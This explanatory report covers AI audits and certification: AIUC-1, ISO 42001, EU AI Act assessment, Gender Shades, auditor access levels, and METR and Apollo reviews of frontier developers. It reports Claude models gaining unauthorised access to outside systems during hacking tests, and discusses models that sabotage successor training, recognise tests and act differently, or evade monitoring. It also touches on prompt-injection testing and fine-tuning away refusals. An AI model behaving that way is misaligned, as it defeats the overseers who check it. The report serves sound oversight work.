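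The second is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a file. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with an insurance business. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering in October 2026, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

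Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the procedure. Schellman was the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, and it earns money from these audits. After the client chooses which agents to submit, AIUC looks for gaps in the client's controls and helps to close them. AIUC then tests the agent with realistic attacks, such as hiding instructions in a document the agent will read (prompt injection) or trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, the outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard. Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks.

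Testing continues after AIUC-1 certification. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that third parties evaluate, at least every three months, whether the system produces harmful outputs such as high-risk advice, biased content or deception.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | An organisation's controls over its information systems | Particular AI agents and the controls around them |
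| Who writes the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who approves the assessor | Accreditation bodies | The authorities that license accountants | AIUC |
| Does the assessment include attacks on the agent? | Not required | Not required | Yes, by AIUC |
| Follow-up | Yearly audits | A new examination, usually each year | Quarterly tests and a yearly audit |

The benefits office could learn things from AIUC-1 that it could not learn from a 42001 certificate, such as whether a hostile message can make the chatbot reveal another claimant's records. The testing might still miss the Spanish errors, because AIUC would test for its own list of risks and would not check the county's 95% claim.

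In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. His main concern is that AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

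AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because the company would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This incentive is real, but it covers only harms that lead to an insurance claim. A person who misses a housing payment because of a wrong answer may never find out why. AIUC also helps clients fix their gaps before it tests them, which the rule against consulting forbids 42001 certifiers to do. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, so the final audit is separate from the advice, but the technical tests are not.

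### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The certificates above are voluntary, but conformity assessment is compulsory for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. These systems fall into two groups. The first is for sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The second covers products, such as lifts, that already need outside assessment under certain EU safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in such products.

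In seven of the eight high-risk areas, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) carries out the assessment itself, without an external audit. For other high-risk systems, whether an external audit is needed depends on the product and on which standards the provider has followed.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
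| Listed uses in the seven areas other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under listed safety laws, such as lifts | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

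A notified body is an outside assessor that a national government has designated. It reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, can demand more evidence or run its own tests, and returns for periodic audits. A public market surveillance authority takes its place for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

A provider that assesses itself has to check its quality management system and compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, including those on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also verify that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. If it changes the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment. Authorities can demand the documents and impose fines of up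 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties.

The software that ranks job applicants for the Manhattan insurer would be high-risk under the EU AI Act if its vendor sold it in Paris. The vendor would have to examine far more than the impact ratios that New York requires, but no outsider would have to check its conclusions. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the seven high-risk areas other than biometrics. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the one the chatbot runs on.

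The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the harmonised standards. That October, they released a draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, for comment and adopted measures intended to get the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The delay also affects who assesses biometric systems, because a provider of these systems must go to a notified body if it has no standards or common specifications to apply.

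The Commission cited the missing standards as a main reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the duties for the listed uses would otherwise have begun.

A 42001 certificate does not fill this gap. 42001 is now a European standard, and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, published its edition in May. But adoption alone does not create a presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18286 specifically for the Act. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, from a company that sells certification, describes 42001 as "rapidly becoming a recognized means" of demonstrating responsible AI governance in the context of the Act. A buyer could easily take that to mean legal compliance.

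### Do certificates spread good practice or false confidence?

The case for certificates is that they make companies do useful work they might otherwise put off. To pass stage 2, the chatbot vendor needs records of who approved each change, and it has to keep them current because the auditors return within a year. A small buyer such as the benefits office could never inspect the vendor so thoroughly. If enough buyers ask for the same certificate, the vendor also has a commercial reason to improve its practices for all of them.

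Companies are taking an interest in certification. In 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation for 42001 and 12 more applying. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it held accreditation from British, Dutch and American bodies, and reported rapidly growing demand. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, also described a surge of interest, but they work for Schellman, which, like BSI, sells 42001 certification. KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to have an AI capability certified under AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported that the finance software company BlackLine followed in November.

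These announcements are evidence of demand for certification, but not evidence that it makes AI safer. A certified company may have fewer failures because the audit improved its work, or because well-run companies are more likely to apply. Telling which is true would require failure rates from before and after certification, and the same figures for similar companies that did not apply, but none of the announcements includes this data.

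There is more direct evidence that sellers encourage buyers to read too much into certificates. In May, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". An audit and tests can support the narrower claim that particular agents met particular requirements at the time. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* likewise markets the certificate as a way to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in business. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), acknowledges in *Schellman CEO* that if major risks fall outside the scope of an assessment, "customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system".

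Marketing claims do not show how many buyers believe them, and a careful buyer can still learn something from a certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, model versions, tools and data the AIUC-1 audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. For a 42001 certificate, the benefits office could ask for the statement of applicability and any open nonconformities. Certifiers could make this easier by publishing both, with trade secrets removed, which would also put some pressure on companies to fix minor faults before the auditor's next visit.

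AIUC is unusually well placed to show whether certification works. It tests the same agents every three months and, as an insurer, has a reason to track the losses they cause. If it gave outside researchers the full results, including those for agents that failed or dropped out, the researchers could check whether certified agents become harder to attack over time and whether good test results predict fewer losses.

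## What auditors are allowed to see

Outside researchers can study AIUC's test results only with AIUC's permission. Most auditors of AI systems need similar permission, and what they can see limits what they can conclude. Some see only what an ordinary customer sees, while others can inspect a model's internal workings, read the developer's documents and question its staff.

### Audits without the developer's consent

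Anyone can test a system that is open to the public. Suppose a charity suspects that the county's chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish, and neither the county nor the vendor will cooperate. The charity could create test accounts that differ only in language, ask the same 200 questions from each and have an adviser mark the answers. A gap in the scores would be good evidence that language affects the quality of the answers. But real claimants may ask different questions from the ones the charity wrote.

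The charity could instead ask claimants for copies of their own conversations, a method called data donation. Diakopoulos considers donated data closer to real use than data from simulated users, which makes the findings harder for a company to dispute. But volunteers may not be typical. People who got a bad answer are probably more eager to share it, and the Spanish speakers among them may have asked harder questions.

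A scraper, a program that collects web pages automatically, could visit the careers pages of thousands of New York employers every month and record which ones post a bias audit. It would find only what employers had published, and many websites forbid scraping in their terms of use.

With all three methods, the company cannot narrow the scope or delay the report, but the auditor can test only products that are already on sale. The public therefore already has access to any dangerous ability the auditor finds. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety filters on a public product may hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits may prevent an auditor from running enough tests.

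### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known audits of this kind, tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, which they chose to get a good balance of men and women and of skin types. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the lighter three types as "lighter" and the others as "darker". In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++.

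In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the percentage of faces that each service misclassified.

| Service | Everyone, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
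| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

In 2017, darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but at least 61% of each service's errors, a gap that the overall error rates hid. Because the African portraits were often of lower quality than the European ones, Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types. In that group, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

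The researchers could not establish the cause from outside. They suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, but none of the companies had described that data.

All three companies in the original audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not compare how much those two had improved with how much the audited companies had. They had also not chosen those two at random. Kairos had publicly discussed the first audit, and police were using Amazon's software. Still, the publicity probably caused much of the change, because the named companies improved quickly and improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted.

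That improvement may have been narrow, because companies may fix only the fault that an auditor has published. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Researchers had already publicly audited Microsoft and Amazon on guessing gender. On that task, the gap between their best-served and worst-served groups was at most half a percentage point, while Clarifai, which nobody had audited, had a gap of 19 points. But when the services guessed people's ages, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon.

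### What each degree of access adds

An auditor who has the developer's cooperation can see more. The table sets out what each degree of access can establish.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product only | The answers any customer would get | Whether the released service treats Spanish speakers worse | What an unreleased or unfiltered version would do |
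| Black-box, with cooperation | Answers, sometimes from versions without safety filters | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Failures that none of the auditor's prompts trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal figures, such as the probability of each word | How likely a particular rare answer is | Much of how the model arrives at it |
| White-box | All the internals, with the ability to retrain the model | Whether a suppressed ability returns after a little retraining | How the developer built the model and decided to release it |
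| Documents and staff | Training data, internal test results, decisions and the people who made them | Whether the developer knew of a fault and what it did | Whether the live system matches the documents |

Grey-box access can save an enormous number of tests. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

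P(reply) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a wrong reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05. Its probability is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A black-box auditor would have to ask the question about 10,000 times to expect that reply once, but a grey-box auditor can calculate the probability directly. But the calculation covers only that exact reply to that exact question, and the model could make the same mistake in many other words.

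White-box access lets an auditor use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, instead of guessing at them. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, so software can use it to move step by step towards a failure. This is harder with text than with images because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, so researchers use approximations or alter the model's internal state directly.

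A white-box auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small number of examples. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them, and a little fine-tuning can make the model answer again. An auditor who tries this learns what someone could do with a stolen copy.

The boundaries between these categories vary from paper to paper. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as a white-box method, but Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a service's logs, prompts and settings but not the model's internals, which is roughly the access the benefits office has to its chatbot. Because "grey-box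 access" can mean different things, an auditor should list exactly what they saw.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets auditors only query a system and see its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Tests cover only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs and may miss a rare failure. A black-box auditor also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a county's chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the model itself may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its harmful answer. In the second case, removing the filter later could let such answers through. A developer who knows what questions the auditor will ask can also correct the answers to those questions and leave the underlying fault in place.

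Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. A white-box auditor could record the model's internal activity while users reveal that they are conservative or liberal, then train a simple classifier to predict from that activity which they are. If the classifier fails, the model may not represent users' politics at all. That failure would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations without it, but not proof, since a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

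They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may give regulators and the public false confidence.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Querying a system shows how it behaves, works for any type of model and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To check the county's statement that 95% of answers are correct, an auditor needs conversations and someone who knows the benefit rules, and the model's internals would add little. But if a developer claims that nobody could make its model help with a biological weapon, even after stealing it, an auditor who cannot fine-tune the model has no good way to check.

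Auditors rarely get to choose their level of access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI had only black-box access at the end of 2025, although a few government institutes had tried deeper access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies as becoming more restrictive to protect their competitive advantage. Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek are among the exceptions because their developers have published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can inspect or retrain these models without permission, but they cannot learn from the weights what the developer knew at release.

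### Documents and the people behind them

An auditor needs records from the developer, and Charnock and colleagues sort the useful ones into four kinds: those on the training data, the model's deployment, the company's internal tests and its safeguards. For instance, an auditor who can read the standing instructions that the company gives its model can tell whether the model failed to answer a question because it lacked the information or because the instructions forbade it to answer.

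Companies can share very different amounts of these records. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. That is better than nothing, but METR would have needed the results themselves to check the statement. Fuller access can reveal problems nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

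In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), a Scientific American article, Maurice Chiodo argues that documents are useless to auditors who don't have access to people. Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told the magazine.

Giving auditors a large number of files can hide a problem as effectively as denying them access. An employee can point the auditor to the one meeting where managers discussed a failed test, or explain that nobody follows the written procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that documents describe what a company intended, which may differ from what it runs.

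Chiodo overstates the point. People forget, leave the company or have reasons to protect themselves, and an auditor with no records cannot tell when an interviewee is wrong. Auditors need to be able to check interviews and records against each other. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff, read incident reports and meeting notes, and pick some logs at random so that the company cannot hand over only the flattering ones.

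Auditors also need time. A code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With three weeks or less, they say, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they mostly find obvious problems. But over a longer period, the company may change the model so much that the evaluators have tested a version it never releases.

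### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about leaks. Model weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and even limited access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the token probabilities that a grey-box auditor sees. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it, for example to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Helping auditors also takes staff time and can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, and wants training data and weights protected.

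Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also limit access to protect their reputations and avoid legal liability, since deeper access could expose a model's weaknesses or the company's careless handling of risk. They also doubt that auditors are the greatest threat to trade secrets, because AI companies constantly recruit researchers from each other, who take what they know with them. This is a fair response to concerns about know-how, but it is less convincing for model weights, since one stolen copy could do lasting harm. The strength of the security argument therefore depends on whether auditors can examine a model without being able to copy it.

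### Ways to look without taking

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to work at the company's premises, on its machines, and take nothing away. Companies that are considering a merger already use "clean rooms" to let a few people study a rival's confidential records. Casper and colleagues also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. On-site work gives auditors a lot of freedom, but it is slow and expensive, and the company may be able to watch what they look at.

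Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analyses on the model and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access if the auditor can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. Such an interface is hard to build safely because a carefully chosen series of harmless-looking requests might let someone reconstruct part of the model. The researchers therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a request.

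A secure enclave goes further by using hardware to seal off a computation, so that the auditor cannot copy the model and the company cannot see the tests. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues note that the trial involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

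In a third arrangement, the developer runs the tests on the auditor's behalf. The auditor writes and debugs the tests on a mock model and mock data with the same structure as the real ones, then submits the tests to run on the real system. The chatbot's vendor could use this to let an auditor analyse claimants' conversations without reading them. The auditor would have to trust that the vendor had run the tests unchanged and on the right version. The vendor would also see the tests and could prepare for them next time. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, which rules out the simplest version of this arrangement.

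After an audit, the company may still want to keep some findings private. A common proposal is to give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, and publish a version with the sensitive parts blacked out. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and be free to publish what they found. Anthropic would keep the right to remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

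Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Some redactions are justified, because a report on a model's safeguards could show people how to get around them. But a reader cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contains instructions for an attack or an embarrassing result. It would help if the auditor marked the place and general reason for every cut, and if someone outside the company ruled on disputed ones. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, and this could also cover redactions. If a company withholds something without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against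 the company. Financial auditors already do something similar when a client limits what they can examine.

### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

None of these arrangements helps a researcher the company has not invited. Someone who creates test accounts or scrapes a website may break its terms of use, and the company can close the accounts or sue. In the United States, researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. A group of researchers who wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination went to court, and in 2020 a federal district court held in Sandvig v. Barr that breaking a website's terms of use is not in itself a crime under the Act. That ruling does not bind other courts, and it does not stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

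Gender Shades largely avoided this problem because the companies sold their software to developers, and an auditor could use it just as a developer would. Researchers who study a chatbot's safeguards often cannot use it as an ordinary customer would. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, and this may look exactly like misuse to the company.

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues call on policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. A legislature could protect researchers from lawsuits, while a developer could promise not to sue them or close their accounts. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice, and they warn against leaving a liability gap. For example,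 if the charity published claimants' conversations without removing their names, the claimants should still be able to seek compensation.

If the developer decides what counts as good faith, it can protect researchers who report quietly and exclude those who embarrass it. A legal definition would be safer for researchers, especially if it let them publish after giving the company a fixed period to respond. Gender Shades gave similar notice, sending its results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the findings became public.

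## Outside assessment of frontier AI companies

Gender Shades tested products that anyone could buy, but serious harm at a frontier AI company can begin before there is a product to test, so outside assessors have started to examine the companies as well as their models. Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose system "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best available. They want audits of its developer to cover four risks: misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

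### How a sound test of a model can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion drawn from treating one part of something as if it were the whole. Judging the benefits office's chatbot by its language model alone would be a small example, because the model was sound but relied on a search tool that fetched out-of-date payment rates. At a frontier company, the whole is much larger and includes the digital systems, the computing hardware and the company's governance. The risk arises from how these interact.

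An auditor's test of one part of an AI company can be accurate and still give false reassurance about the company as a whole. The released model might be safe while the company's own staff use a stronger, unreleased one. The model might refuse every dangerous request while its weights are stored on a server that a thief could break into. A filter might work well in the chat product but be missing from the version sold to software developers. The company might have an excellent written release policy that its chief executive regularly waives.

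Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released versions. An auditor who tested only the released Claude would have seen a model with its safeguards on, and could not have learned from its answers that a test environment was connected to the internet.

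An outside assessment led Anthropic to find the fourth incident. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have noticed the missing set if it had not had to prepare records for an outside party.

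### Four levels of assurance

Audits of a company can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor takes more of the company's information on trust. The third column of the table shows what each level would leave unresolved.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still escape | Position in January 2026 |
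|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Faults elsewhere in the company, or in records it did not hand over | The best current practice; about $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Careful concealment | A near-term goal for the leading developers; $1 million or more |
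| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Deception good enough to survive those checks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Dangers that the company itself does not know about | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims it has never trained a model above a certain size. An AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's list of training runs. At AAL-2, the auditor could also compare the list with purchase records for chips and question the engineers. Neither audit would reliably uncover a secret run on rented hardware if everyone involved had agreed to hide it. To rule that out, the auditor would have to account for all the computing power the company could have used. Proving that something does not exist is hard in any audit, and this difficulty is probably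 a large part of why the top levels still need research.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Assessors have since moved in that direction. METR (2025) had already planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity", and to combine the results into a picture of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally. Assessors got deeper access in the autumn, but none of the assessments below comes close to AAL-3 or AAL-4.

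### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic argues in published reports, claim by claim, that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. An outside review of such a report resembles an accountant's attestation engagement because the company has already done the measuring. In October, METR published a review of the part about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

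Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The next three concern the models' inclinations. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, considers it very unlikely that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour has gone unnoticed, and expects little harm from misalignment that shows up only in some situations. Two more concern safeguards such as monitoring, which Anthropic thinks would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or occasional misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affected everything the model did. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned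 is low.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 10% chance that such a model is able to do catastrophic harm covertly, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The chance of catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.08%. If a later model were certain to have that ability and nothing else changed, the chance would rise tenfold, to 0.8%. It therefore matters which of the three factors keeps the total low.

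Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 2026. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their judgment relied on the 10% in the calculation, which is the factor most likely to rise with the next model.

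This verdict rested on thin evidence. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Even this limited access was useful, because the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

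METR had also judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it in an earlier review. In a February report, Anthropic had claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development, based partly on a staff survey about how useful the model was. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

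### Why evaluators want to work inside

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders cannot properly assess frontier AI companies by testing a finished model shortly before its release. It gives three reasons. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do damage there, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Second, many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it and how staff respond to alarms. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

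Apollo points to a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outside evaluators usually receive a model, so testing at that stage could not have caught it. This is a strong argument for earlier access but a weaker one for embedding evaluators in the company, since a developer could send out early versions for testing. Evaluators would then have to know which versions to request, however. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

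In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give its evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

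The pledges left most of the terms open. When it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On the same day, 18 September, an open letter proposed some. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and sets five conditions:

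- Evaluators control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms. The company may redact for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
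- The company cannot retaliate over unflattering results, and the evaluators' funding survives them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and other organisations that would do the embedding, so they have an interest in the practice spreading. But the conditions limit what those organisations can accept and make it possible to compare companies by one standard.

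### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that they have company hardware and a workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. The loss of the veto is a real change from the terms of METR's October review, but Anthropic has kept the power to redact, which turned out to matter a great deal.

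On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Under the agreements, each assessor gets "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what its assessment needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It also called them a first phase, so broader access may follow.

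Within those limits, the assessments are substantial. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. It can question versions of the model saved during the run, read training transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the model's internals and publish some of what it learns, but its role is closer to consulting than to auditing because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

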